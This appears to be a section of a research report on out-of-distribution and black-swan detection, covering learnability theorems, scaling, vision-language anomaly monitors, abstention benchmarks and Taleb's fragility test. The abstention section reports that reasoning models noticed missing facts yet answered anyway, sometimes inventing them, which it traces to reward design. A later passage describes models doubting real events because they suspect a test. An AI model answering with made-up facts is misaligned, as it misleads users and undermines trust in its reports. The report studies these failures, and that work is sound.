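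### Why a perfect density model is not enough

Generative models avoid the confusion with labels. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* still calls density estimation the best possible detection method in theory. Li and colleagues reject this even for a perfect model. If *p*(*x*) is the density of familiar inputs and α is the base rate of foreign ones, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an input is foreign:

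P(OOD | *x*) / P(familiar | *x*) = [*p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*)] × [α / (1 − α)]

Only the ratio *p*(*x* | OOD) / *p*(*x*) depends on the input. A perfect density model gives the denominator, but familiar data contains no information about the numerator.

Li and colleagues give an example with a single measurement. Familiar readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and foreign readings follow N(2,1). The readings −2 and 2 have the same density under the familiar distribution, so a density score can't distinguish them. But the ratio of the foreign density to the familiar density is exp(2*x* − 2), which is about 7.4 at 2 and about 0.0025 at −2, so a reading of 2 is strong evidence of a foreign source and a reading of −2 is strong evidence against one.

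The best detector here simply ranks readings from low to high. A badly wrong density model, which places the centre of the familiar data far to the left of zero, produces that ranking, because it treats larger readings as less probable. A worse model of the familiar data is therefore a better detector. But this works only if the foreign readings are in fact on the right, as the AUROCs for the two possible directions show:

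| Novelty score | Foreign readings follow N(2,1) | Foreign readings follow N(−2,1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low density under the true familiar curve | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Ratio that assumes N(2,1) | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The example proves that density is not the best score when the direction is known. Someone who doesn't know the direction might still prefer density, because it gives up some accuracy in the first case to avoid failing badly in the second.

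*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) gives a precise version of this defence. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, ranking inputs by the ratio *p*(*x* | OOD)/*p*(*x*) gives the highest possible rate of correct alarms at every false alarm rate. If foreign inputs are spread evenly over the space, *p*(*x* | OOD) is constant and the ratio is proportional to 1/*p*(*x*). Ranking by low density is then optimal and requires no examples of foreign inputs.

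But whether foreign inputs are spread evenly depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose the density of familiar data is 0.4 around one reading and 0.2 around another. If engineers stretch the scale fourfold around the first reading only, its density drops to 0.1, and it looks more novel than the second. The ratio between the familiar and foreign densities doesn't change, because stretching divides both by four. Järve and colleagues suspect that a scale on which foreign inputs are evenly spread always exists, but leave the proof to future work. Finding that scale for an unknown event would also require knowing something about the event.

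They trained a generative model on a classifier's features instead of raw pixels. The AUROC was 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, and 0.731 with the two reversed. They judged the density-based scores competitive with leading detectors, so the failure of likelihood on house numbers does not rule out density-based detection.

The amount of detail in a model also matters. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with a thousand breeds of dog and ten of cat, in which cats and dogs are equally common and so are the breeds within each species. A model that records every breed gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed, so it rates any dog as much more novel than any cat. This is useless for finding aeroplanes, and a model that records only "cat" and "dog" would work better.

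Some researchers replace density with typicality, testing whether an input resembles the bulk of familiar data in some overall property. The difficulty is then choosing the property. Suppose a familiar input consists of 10,000 independent readings, each following N(0,1). Its length (the square root of the sum of the squared readings) will almost always be near 100, and its average will almost always be within a few hundredths of zero. An input in which every reading is exactly 1 also has a length of 100, so it looks typical by length, even though its average of 1 is far outside the usual range.

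Li and colleagues found that real networks show the same conflict between modelling familiar data and detecting foreign data. They modelled the features of each ImageNet class as a bell-shaped cloud, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance, and then made the clouds' shape less and less accurate. The model fitted familiar pictures worse but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet did reasonably well at detecting the wildlife photographs but failed badly on textures, partly because it could often reconstruct them from noisy versions despite never having trained on them.

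### What mathematicians can prove about learning to detect

The tests by Li and colleagues leave open whether some other method could succeed with familiar data alone. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, treat this as a question in learning theory. They consider pairs consisting of a familiar and a foreign distribution, mixed in some proportion. An algorithm *A* receives a sample *S* of *n* familiar examples and chooses a rule from a set of available rules. Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

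E[*R*(*A*(*S*)) − min *R*(*h*)] ≤ ε(*n*)

where *R* is a rule's average error on the mixture, the minimum (strictly, the infimum) is over all available rules *h*, and ε(*n*) shrinks to zero as *n* grows. The same ε(*n*) has to work for every pair under consideration. In other words, enough familiar data must bring the algorithm close to the best available rule, whatever the foreign inputs turn out to be.

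Fang and colleagues proved that detection is not learnable if every pair of familiar and foreign distributions is allowed. The main obstacle is overlap between the two. Suppose 20% of familiar inputs fall in a region that also contains all the foreign ones. A rule that accepts this region misses every foreign input, and a rule that rejects it raises a false alarm for 20% of the familiar ones. If 5% of all inputs are foreign, accepting gives an error of 5% and rejecting gives 19%. If half are foreign, accepting gives 50% and rejecting gives 10%. The familiar training data is the same in both cases, so an algorithm cannot use it to determine which rule is better.

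A second theorem shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions never overlap. It concerns sets of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that more data leads to a good rule, but in detection it does not. Fang and colleagues proved similar results for AUROC, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to set a threshold.

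They also found conditions under which detection is learnable. One is that only finitely many inputs are possible and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital pictures is finite, but a CIFAR-sized picture has 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ pictures, so the guarantee is of little practical use. They also showed that nearest-neighbour detection succeeds with enough data for far OOD inputs in a bounded space. They left near OOD inputs as an open question and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

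### Endlessly many worlds fit the same data

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) allowed the algorithm to choose any rule and relaxed the definition of success. Learning is uniform if some number of examples, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair of distributions. It is non-uniform if the algorithm always eventually stops with a good rule, but nobody can say beforehand how many examples it will need.

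They proved that even non-uniform learning is impossible if we know only that the familiar and foreign inputs don't overlap. For example, suppose the familiar inputs are a million numbers scattered between 0 and 1, and every foreign input is one other number, 0.7. After seeing a thousand familiar numbers, a detector that accepts numbers it hasn't seen will miss every foreign input, while one that rejects them will reject about 99.9% of the familiar inputs. More data would help with this particular list, but a longer list could always produce the same sample. The detector has to work for all of the infinitely many pairs of familiar and foreign distributions that fit its sample.

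Garov and Chaudhuri also showed that if a share α of inputs is foreign, no algorithm can keep its average error below α(1 − α) for every such pair. When 1% of inputs are foreign, this limit is 0.99%. A detector that never raises an alarm has an error of 1%, so for rare events the best guarantee is barely better than having no detector.

Further assumptions change the answer. The table gives their results for pairs that don't overlap.

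| What else is known | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| A minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs | Possible | Possible if the familiar region also has a known maximum width |
| A limit on how sharply the familiar or the foreign density can change | Possible | Possible if the familiar region also has a known maximum width |
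| The familiar region is convex, with no holes or dents (two or more dimensions) | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| The familiar region is convex and familiar inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in general |

The limit on sharpness is called Hölder continuity. A density *f* has this property if |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *C*‖*x* − *y*‖^γ for known constants *C* and γ. The foreign density is zero at every familiar input, and if it has this property it cannot rise quickly from there, so few foreign inputs can lie very close to familiar ones. If the familiar density has the property instead, it must be low near any foreign input, so the detector can safely accept only regions where familiar data is dense. This gives density scores a guarantee that they lack in the N(0,1) example, where the two curves overlap.

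### The procedure on a number line

Garov and Chaudhuri give a method for when foreign inputs are known to lie more than a distance τ from every familiar one. The detector considers every pair of distributions that could have produced its training data, and accepts an input only if it is not foreign in any of them. It can therefore accept every input within τ of a training example.

Suppose a gauge normally reads between 0 and 4. The detector isn't given this range, but engineers know that foreign readings are more than 1 away from every familiar reading. If the training examples are 0.5, 1.0 and 3.5, the detector accepts any reading within 1 of an example, which covers −0.5 to 2.0 and 2.5 to 4.5.

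| New reading | Detector's decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | Accept | Correct, because the reading is familiar |
| 2.2 | Reject | False alarm, because the reading is familiar but too far from the examples |
| 4.3 | Accept | Harmless, because no foreign reading can be this close to a familiar one |
| 6.0 | Reject | Correct alarm |

The detector never misses a foreign reading, even with only three examples. More examples can only reduce false alarms. Adding 2.9 to the training data makes the detector also accept everything from 1.9 to 3.9, which closes the gap around 2.2.

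Suppose the engineers are wrong and a foreign reading of 4.4 is possible. The detector would accept it, and no amount of familiar data would reveal the mistake. Reducing τ to 0.3 would make the detector reject that reading, but it would then accept only readings from 0.2 to 1.3 and from 3.2 to 3.8. It would need many more examples to avoid false alarms.

The number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of measurements. With ten gauges that each range from 0 to 4, covering every familiar combination takes at least 1,024 examples if τ is 1 and more than a million if τ is 0.5. An image network's features have hundreds of dimensions or more, though real data usually fills only a small part of that space.

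In *GradPCA*, Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025) start from the same difficulty. They call detection against arbitrary foreign distributions ill-posed because no detector is best for all of them. They propose finding the region where familiar inputs can occur and flagging everything outside it. An input outside that region must be foreign, whatever the foreign distribution is. But if familiar readings follow N(0,1), every number is possible, so the ideal detector of this kind would never raise an alarm.

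### Which assumption a black swan would satisfy

Past data give little indication of how far a black swan will be from familiar inputs. A simulation such as Lin and Emanuel's might provide this distance for a grey swan, but nobody can simulate a black swan, because nobody has imagined it.

The distance also depends on what the detector measures. Dogs differ from cats in many ways, but the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave them almost the same features. Richer features make an unforeseen input more likely to stand out in at least one dimension, but they also add irrelevant dimensions that can hide it.

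An event with an extreme impact will eventually push some measurement, such as the number of deaths or the price of houses, far outside its usual range. This is the best reason to think black swans satisfy the distance assumption, but it may apply only after the lead time has passed. The first patients with a seemingly routine virus may look like patients with any other virus. Most of the individual loans behind the insurance contracts of 2007 would have looked ordinary too. In such cases the new inputs overlap with familiar ones, and even the weakest assumption in the table fails.

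Treating a whole batch as one input can help. A month in which mortgages fail across the country may be unlike any month in the record, although each failing mortgage is familiar. Someone still has to decide beforehand which inputs to combine.

Smoothness is easier to defend because it only requires a limit on the familiar density, and people can check familiar data for violations, though no finite sample can prove that the limit holds. It is still necessary to assume that familiar and foreign inputs never overlap, and misuse disguised as ordinary requests would violate that assumption.

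The theorems describe the worst case, so they do not imply that every black swan will go undetected. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data is easier to handle than the worst case. The theorems do rule out a guarantee based on familiar data alone. Promising to detect unforeseen events requires an assumption about what those events will be like, and more training data cannot confirm that assumption.

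### Recommendations and replies

Li and colleagues advise developers to decide whether they want to detect a change or cope with it. A hospital may prefer a model that works on images from another hospital's scanner to one that flags them. Networks are often designed to ignore such changes, known as covariate shift, so using their predictions to detect these changes works against the design. For new classes, the paper recommends adding an "anything else" class if developers can collect representative examples. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic in settings such as driving, where the surprises are different each time. They advise caution with ensembles and Bayesian methods when familiar data is plentiful. They find that training on many classes helps, but that larger models alone do not remove the problem.

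Their main recommendation is to develop methods to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Their own objection applies here, because the estimate requires *p*(*x* | OOD), which nobody has for an unforeseen event. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, had already argued that the likelihood ratio is a principled score and not just a fix for failing density models, but calculating it still requires an out-of-distribution distribution.

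More recent methods estimate the right quantity, the ratio between the familiar and foreign distributions, but use a chosen stand-in for the foreign one. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tests whether each pixel of an image comes from a familiar or a foreign distribution, and takes its foreign examples from outlier exposure because the true ones are unknown. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) estimates the ratio directly, with 300,000 images from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection as its reference distribution. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, several rival ratio estimators gave heavily overlapping scores to familiar and near-OOD images.

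Some apparent failures of detection come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) examines a detector that scored an AUROC of 0.326 on a collection of documents, far worse than guessing. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the detector had been trained on memos. When Balachandran removed them from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Critics therefore need to rule out a faulty test before taking a low score as proof that detection is impossible.

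The gap that Li and colleagues describe remained after the correction. Balachandran compared detectors with an oracle in 19 settings without this flaw, across seven datasets. The oracle's AUROC was between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data closed the gap. For messages from an online discussion group about Macintosh hardware, the oracle reached 0.88 and the detectors only 0.51 to 0.60. The model contained most of the information needed to recognize these messages, but the detectors could not extract it without examples.

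*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* proposes judging a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions. The monitor should then pass a photograph of a dog in fog if the classifier labels it correctly, but reject an aeroplane labelled "cat". This standard suits a safety alarm better than judging the monitor by whether it can tell where an input came from. However, it doesn't give the monitor any new information, so an aeroplane for which the classifier computes cat-like features would still get through.

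## The view that more capable models will notice novelty by themselves

Li and colleagues found some of the clearest failures in networks with very narrow training, such as the one trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which could not pick out a dog. An obvious remedy is to train on far more classes. A model trained on much of what people have written and photographed has already seen dogs, so fewer inputs are new to it. It has also had to learn features that separate many kinds of thing, so a new kind is more likely to stand out. And if it can reason in words, it may be able to work out what is odd about a scene and whether it matters. Traffic lights on a trailer have confused self-driving cars, but a model that has learned what trailers are for could infer that nobody needs to obey those lights.

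If this is right, special research on detectors adds little, because the next general-purpose model will do the job better anyway.

### Fewer surprises, or more visible ones

The view combines two claims, that fewer events will surprise a more capable model and that the model will more easily recognize the surprises that remain.

Suppose a small model encounters 100 kinds of event that were absent from its training data, and flags 60 of them. A larger model's training data covers 80 of the 100, and it flags ten of the other 20. The number of unflagged surprises falls from 40 to ten, which is a large gain if the larger model handles the 80 correctly. But the share of surprises flagged also falls, from 60% to 50%, so the larger model misses fewer surprises without being better at noticing what is new to it. That ability matters more for black swans, because even a fuller record of the past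 doesn't convincingly point to them.

Benchmarks tend to mix up the two claims because the test pictures stay the same while the training data grows. The early evidence for the view looked impressive. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) started from networks already trained on a large general collection, a step called pretraining. An image network pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 categories, separated CIFAR-100 pictures from CIFAR-10 ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from a previous best of 0.85. On a benchmark of genetic sequences, pretraining raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.77. Adding ten labelled outliers per class raised the two figures to 0.99 and 0.86.

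But a collection with 21,000 categories includes plenty of the ordinary animals and vehicles that make up CIFAR-10. The pictures were therefore not new to the network, even though their categories were not among the classifier's possible answers.

Li and colleagues found the same overlap when they compared 54 image models, using the largest softmax probability as the score. The out-of-distribution images came from ImageNet-OOD, which is drawn entirely from ImageNet-21k. Among weaker classifiers, detection improved roughly in line with accuracy. Above about 75% accuracy, the pretraining data mattered more. AUROC jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which had already seen the "new" classes, even though they were about as accurate as the other models in that range. These results are good evidence for the first claim but provide almost no support for the second.

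Outsiders usually can't check commercial models for such an overlap. Most developers of models that handle both pictures and text don't release their training data, and *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for these models, concludes that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution becomes ill-defined as a result. A high score on supposedly novel pictures may then show only that the model was trained on similar ones.

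### What scale left undone

Li and colleagues also ran a scaling experiment with twelve image models, and scale improved detection. The largest model, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, was pretrained on internet-scale data without labels. With the largest logit as the score, it misclassified 45% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar, compared with 85% for the small network ResNet-18.

But the features improved very slowly. Even with the largest model, the oracle, which also trains on foreign features, had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and Li and colleagues regard that error as irreducible. At every model size, the best of six ordinary scores did worse than the oracle, and much of the gap came from irrelevant features, as in the smaller networks. The big networks had often learned the relevant difference, but the detectors could not find it.

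This is more direct evidence against the second claim than any of the pretraining results are for it. It is not decisive, because DINOv2 is a 2023 model and the experiment used formulas to score the model's features. A model that can reason about a picture in words has other ways to notice that something is wrong.

### Captions as a yardstick

An intermediate step is to compare pictures with words. CLIP, a vision-language model from 2021, learned from pictures paired with captions. It turns each picture and each caption into a vector, and training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, studied detectors that give CLIP captions for the familiar classes plus some for everything else, such as "an unrelated object". A typical familiarity score is

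exp(*s*_best / τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / τ)

where *s*ⱼ is the similarity between the picture and caption *j*, *s*_best is the highest similarity to any familiar caption, and τ sets how much small differences count.

Suppose the cat-or-dog classifier has "an unrelated object" as a third caption and τ = 0.01 (the similarities here are invented). A cat has similarities of 0.27 to "cat", 0.22 to "dog" and 0.20 to the third caption, so its familiarity is 0.99. An aeroplane has similarities of 0.18, 0.17 and 0.22, so its familiarity is only 0.02, even though nobody supplied a picture of an aeroplane. But if rewording the third caption lowers the aeroplane's similarity to it to 0.17, the aeroplane's familiarity rises to 0.58.

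Lee, Cao and colleagues found that caption-based detectors generally beat detectors that use images alone, which can miss a new kind of object that looks like a familiar one. The caption-based detectors also coped well with noisy images, but they were highly sensitive to how the captions were phrased. This is a problem when nobody knows what the captions need to cover. CLIP did best when it was given the names of the foreign classes, which is how Fort and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.948 for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10. Nobody could supply such a name for a black swan in advance.

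Adapting CLIP to a particular task can damage its broad knowledge. In *Beyond Raw Similarity*, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2026) therefore kept an unmodified copy alongside one adapted to ImageNet. They summed four similarities, comparing each copy's image vector with each copy's caption vector. An out-of-distribution image that scores high with the adapted copy must also score high with the unmodified one to look fully familiar.

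| Version of CLIP | Far OOD: AUROC | Far OOD: FPR@95 | Near OOD: AUROC | Near OOD: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched only | 0.91 | 43% | 0.82 | 59% |
| Adapted only | 0.90 | 46% | 0.81 | 65% |
| Both combined | 0.96 | 19% | 0.89 | 41% |

Adaptation alone made detection slightly worse, and giving the combined version more examples per class steadily raised its accuracy without steadily improving detection. At least in these tests, getting better at classification evidently does not ensure getting better at detecting images outside the known classes. The combined result is strong, though the model still accepted two in five near-OOD pictures as familiar. CLIP learned from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, so few of the objects in these tests can have been new to it, even though they were outside the ImageNet categories.

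### Asking a model whether something is odd

Models that can talk can be tested more directly. *LADBench* (Kondapalli, Radovanovic and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 1,000 generated pictures that would strike a person as wrong, such as a letterbox in the middle of a road or a toddler feeding an alligator at a zoo. Each element is familiar and only the combination is strange, so these pictures test the second claim more closely than a list of new objects would.

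The researchers first sent each picture with no text. If the model's reply didn't mention the fault, they sent the picture again and said that something was wrong with it. They did the same with 100 normal photographs.

| Model | Mentions the fault unprompted | Finds it once told (share of those it missed) | Invents a fault in a normal photo when told there is one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54% | 33% | 80% |
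| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46% | 60% | 70% |
| GPT-5 | 45% | 51% | 90% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 29% | 49% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 27% | 24% | 98% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 4% | 17% | 66% |

The two small open models at the bottom did worst without a prompt, which fits the view that capability helps, and models stronger than any of these have appeared since. The first column may also understate what the models could detect, because a model given only a picture, with no instruction to look for faults, might reasonably just describe the scene. But an unattended alarm has to report faults without being asked. On normal photographs without a prompt, these models almost never reported a fault that wasn't there.

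The last column shows why a stronger prompt doesn't easily fix the problem. Most models reported a fault when told that one existed, even though there was none. A milder prompt, which said only that there might be an anomaly and asked the model to look closely, reduced the rate of false reports to 1% for GPT-5 but only to 56% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The wording of the prompt mattered even more in surveillance video. In *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, whether clips of one to three seconds contained anomalous human behaviour. With one general prompt and three-second clips, the model caught 4% of the anomalous clips and raised no false alarms. When the researchers added the dataset's own list of anomaly types, it caught 53%, and 81% of its alarms were correct, but it was then searching for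 known events rather than unexpected ones.

Some of the misses may occur because what counts as an anomaly depends on the place. Yao and colleagues note that running may be normal in a park and suspicious in a restricted area. A short clip doesn't show which rules apply, so a person new to the site could make the same mistake.

The most encouraging result comes from driving. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks whether the car acted appropriately, which is a better-defined question than whether the scene looked strange. The monitor shows a vision-language model the start of a clip, with the outcome hidden, has it predict what the car should do, and compares the prediction with what the car did. On 235 generated clips, it caught 77% of the inappropriate actions, compared with 54%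 for a single-stage monitor that judged the video directly. It also raised false alarms on 12% of the normal clips, compared with 7% for the single-stage monitor.

Because this monitor reasons about the scene, it can ignore a harmless novelty and flag a dangerous action on an ordinary street. A plain novelty score can't do either, since it only measures distance. However, the evidence covers only 15 families of scenario that people had thought of, and the method fails if the model and the car make the same mistake about the scene.

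### Knowing when not to answer

A model that detects a problem must also respond to it. For a language model, the simplest fallback is to abstain, or decline to answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions that have no proper answer because they rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary fact. One question gives the dose of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give a dog, but omits the dog's weight. An unanswerable question differs from a novel event, but both require the model to detect that its information is insufficient.

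Versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well on average. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason step by step with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that the reasoning versions were 24% worse at abstaining on average. They were worse even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which such training concentrates. Giving one of them more room to reason, from 512 up to 4,096 tokens (short pieces of text), made it more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 produced mixed results.

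The models often wrote in their reasoning that something was missing and then gave a definite answer anyway, sometimes after making up the missing fact. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which reasoning models internally register that a problem has no solution but don't report this. A second system could read the reasoning and flag any doubt. But when Kirichenko and colleagues let their automatic judge read the reasoning, it also found more doubt about questions that did have answers. One of the models had learned to write "Wait" and criticize itself at length regardless of the question.

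Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training reward causes this failure, which is plausible. If a correct answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, guessing scores better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%. On this account, the failure comes from a reward that developers could change. The models in the benchmark, which include GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are also far behind those of late 2026. For both reasons, the results don't show that capable models must be bad at abstaining, but they do show that capability can rise a good deal without improving this ability. The view under discussion assumes that it improves automatically.

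Both kinds of model got better at abstaining when a prompt described the situations in which they should not answer. Like the list of anomaly types for the surveillance clips, the prompt works by specifying what the model should look for.

### News from after the cutoff

Every language model's training data ends at a cutoff date. Later events are new to the model regardless of its size, so they are a natural test of the second claim. FreshQA, one of the datasets in AbstentionBench, includes questions whose correct answers changed after the models' cutoffs. On these questions, models that were more accurate on answerable questions tended to be worse at abstaining. A model that has learned the old answer well has no internal sign that the answer is out of date.

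Surprising events are even harder for a model to handle, because a user's question about one looks the same as a question with a false premise. Suppose a head of state has been captured in a foreign raid, and a user asks what happens next. A model trained to correct false premises may notice that the question is unusual, wrongly conclude that its premise is false, and tell the user that the capture never happened.

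A model can reject a true report of a black swan without making an error in reasoning. Suppose the model puts the odds that such an event has happened since its cutoff at 1 to 10,000, and a user is 100 times as likely to mention the event if it happened as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the user mentions it are 1 to 100, so the model should still disbelieve the user. The better a model has learned how the world normally works, the lower its starting odds for a black swan will be, and the more firmly it will reject a true report.

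A search engine can fix this in principle, provided the model runs a search and accepts the results. If each independent news report is as informative as the user's message, one report brings the odds to even and a second brings them to 100 to 1 in favour.

A model may not believe that a strange event is real if it suspects that someone is testing it. Developers test models with invented situations, so a strange situation is some evidence of a test. A model might think that a staged scenario about the raid is ten times as likely as a real raid. Since a tester could have written every article the model finds, the articles fit both explanations equally well, and the odds stay at ten to one for a test however many it reads. To change its mind, it would need evidence that a tester could not easily fake. A more capable model could be better at finding such evidence, but it could also be better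 at thinking of ways the evidence might be staged.

### The reply about superintelligence

Woodside and Hendrycks listed this view among the criticisms of anomaly detection and answered it in one sentence. They thought it hard to argue that even a superintelligence could detect every malicious actor using a new strategy and every black swan as soon as it begins to emerge, and that nobody could increase the lead time further.

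This reply is weaker than it seems because it is only an argument against perfect detection. People who trust capability can accept that a superintelligence would miss some black swans and still argue that separate detection research would catch few of those.

The point about lead time is stronger. How early anyone can detect an event depends partly on what evidence exists, so a more capable model with the same evidence can't always detect it sooner. For instance, the records of the first patients with a new virus may contain nothing that distinguishes it from a routine one. Unlike a detector that only scores the records it receives, a capable model could still help by requesting a different test, such as sequencing the virus. But it would need some reason to request that test for these few patients among thousands, and a laboratory that could run it in time.

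Malicious actors are a harder case because they can use the same capable models to disguise what they do. If models improve for both sides, the number of unnoticed attacks may not fall.

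## The view that systems should withstand surprises instead of detecting them

Some researchers would rather build systems that survive a surprise whether or not anyone notices it. Detectors, stream monitors and more capable models, by contrast, have to detect a surprise before they can help. The idea of surviving surprises comes mostly from Taleb, who thinks people should stop trying to predict rare disasters and instead assess how much harm those disasters would do to them.

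### Exposure instead of probability

*The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008) starts from a shortage of data on rare events. Taleb suggests that estimating the frequency of a once-in-1,000-days event takes perhaps 3,000 days of records, and that a once-in-5,000-days event takes 15,000 or more. Even 3,000 days give only a 95% chance that the once-in-1,000-days event appears at all. If the rarest events also do the most damage, people know the least about the most damaging events.

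Forecasters fit a formula to ordinary days and extend it to extreme ones, but many formulas fit the same ordinary days and disagree about the extremes. Under a power law, the share of events above a threshold that exceed it a hundredfold is 1 in 10,000 if the exponent α is 2, and 1 in a million if α is 3. Taleb estimated α from more than 40,000 samples of economic data and found an average error above 1, which is too large to distinguish an α of 2 from an α of 3.

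A system's exposure to a shock is easier to examine than the shock's probability. The more debt a bank has, the smaller the error that can make it fail, and anyone with access to its accounts can check that debt today. Taleb therefore advises "clipping tails", or limiting the largest possible loss so that mistakes about its probability matter less. He also recommends redundancy, such as idle cash, though he concedes that it costs money even if no disaster comes. He distrusts stress tests because they usually replay past disasters, and in his data past large losses did not predict later ones.

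### A test for accelerating harm

Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, call something fragile if large shocks harm it disproportionately. A coffee cup survives a thousand light knocks but not one knock a thousand times as hard. If harm were proportional to force, everyday handling would already have broken the cup.

Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, an IMF working paper, turn this into a test:

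*H* = [*f*(*x* + Δ) + *f*(*x* − Δ)] / 2 − *f*(*x*)

Here *f*(*x*) is the loss from a shock of size *x*, and Δ is a step up or down. Suppose a bank would lose 1 billion dollars if house prices fell by 10%, 2 billion if they fell by 20% and 6 billion if they fell by 30%. Then *H* = (1 + 6)/2 − 2 = 1.5. A milder fall than 20% saves the bank 1 billion, but a worse one costs it another 4 billion, so the harm is accelerating. Losses of 1, 2 and 3 would give *H* = 0. (When *f* measures profit or capital instead of loss, the sign reverses and a negative *H* means fragility.)

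Size alone can cause disproportionate harm. In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days, and its own selling pushed the price down. Taleb and colleagues argue that the bank lost far more than it would have on ten separate sales of $7 billion.

The test can work even with a poor model, just as an inaccurate tape measure gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. If the bank's model understates every loss by half, the losses become 0.5, 1 and 3, and *H* is still positive at 0.75. This holds only under certain conditions, including that the model always errs in the same direction.

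When Taleb and colleagues applied the test to 12 large American banks, it changed their ranking. In a scenario of almost no economic growth, Bank 6's capital ratio fell by 15.1 percentage points and Bank 3's by 8.5. The researchers then reran the scenario with cumulative growth three points lower and three points higher. Bank 6 lost another 0.5 points in the worse case and regained 0.4 in the better one, while Bank 3 lost another 4.0 and regained only 2.3. Bank 3 was therefore much more fragile, though Bank 6's 15-point loss was serious even if it barely accelerated.

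The test needs no probabilities, but somebody still has to choose the shock. A bank that looks robust to falling house prices may be fragile to a cyberattack that nobody tested. *Working With Convex Responses* (2022) acknowledges that fragility holds for a single variable and a limited range. The test also misses a sudden jump in losses just outside that range. If the bank would lose 100 billion after a 40% fall in house prices, the three losses above would not reveal it. The test is therefore better suited to grey swans than to black swans.

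### Robustness in machine learning

Hendrycks and colleagues list several ways to make models withstand rare events. They want researchers to push systems to their breaking points in simulated environments, with shocks that permanently change what happens next and feedback from the system's own outputs. The simulations should share the structure of real rare events without copying them, which partly answers Taleb's complaint about stress tests. Hendrycks and colleagues also want tests for competent errors, such as a digital assistant smoothly paying for a flight to the wrong city, which a novelty detector might not flag.

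Training on unusual data, including simulated data, could expose models to situations missing from ordinary data. Models could also keep adapting during use, although attackers could then feed them misleading examples. To counter deliberate attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a form of redundancy in which a system compares images from several cameras to find inconsistencies.

Owners can also clip the tail of an AI agent's losses. Suppose the losses of 1, 2 and 6 belong to a trading agent, and its owners give it an account that holds only 3 and cannot borrow. Its losses become 1, 2 and 3, and *H* falls from 1.5 to 0, whatever caused the shock. The limit protects the owners but not necessarily anyone else, because a thousand agents could each stay within their limits and still crash a market by selling at once.

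More recent work asks for systems that improve under stress, which Taleb calls antifragility. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, defines it through dynamic regret:

*R* = Σₜ ℓₜ(*a*ₜ) − Σₜ ℓₜ(*u*ₜ)

The first sum is the loss from the system's actions *a*ₜ, and the second is the loss from a sequence of comparison actions *u*ₜ, which can be the best action at each moment. A system is antifragile if its regret is a strictly concave function of how much the environment changes. For example, if regret equals the square root of the amount of change, four times as much change only doubles the regret. This is weaker than Taleb's idea of gaining from disorder, because regret that is concave and never goes below zero cannot fall as change increases.

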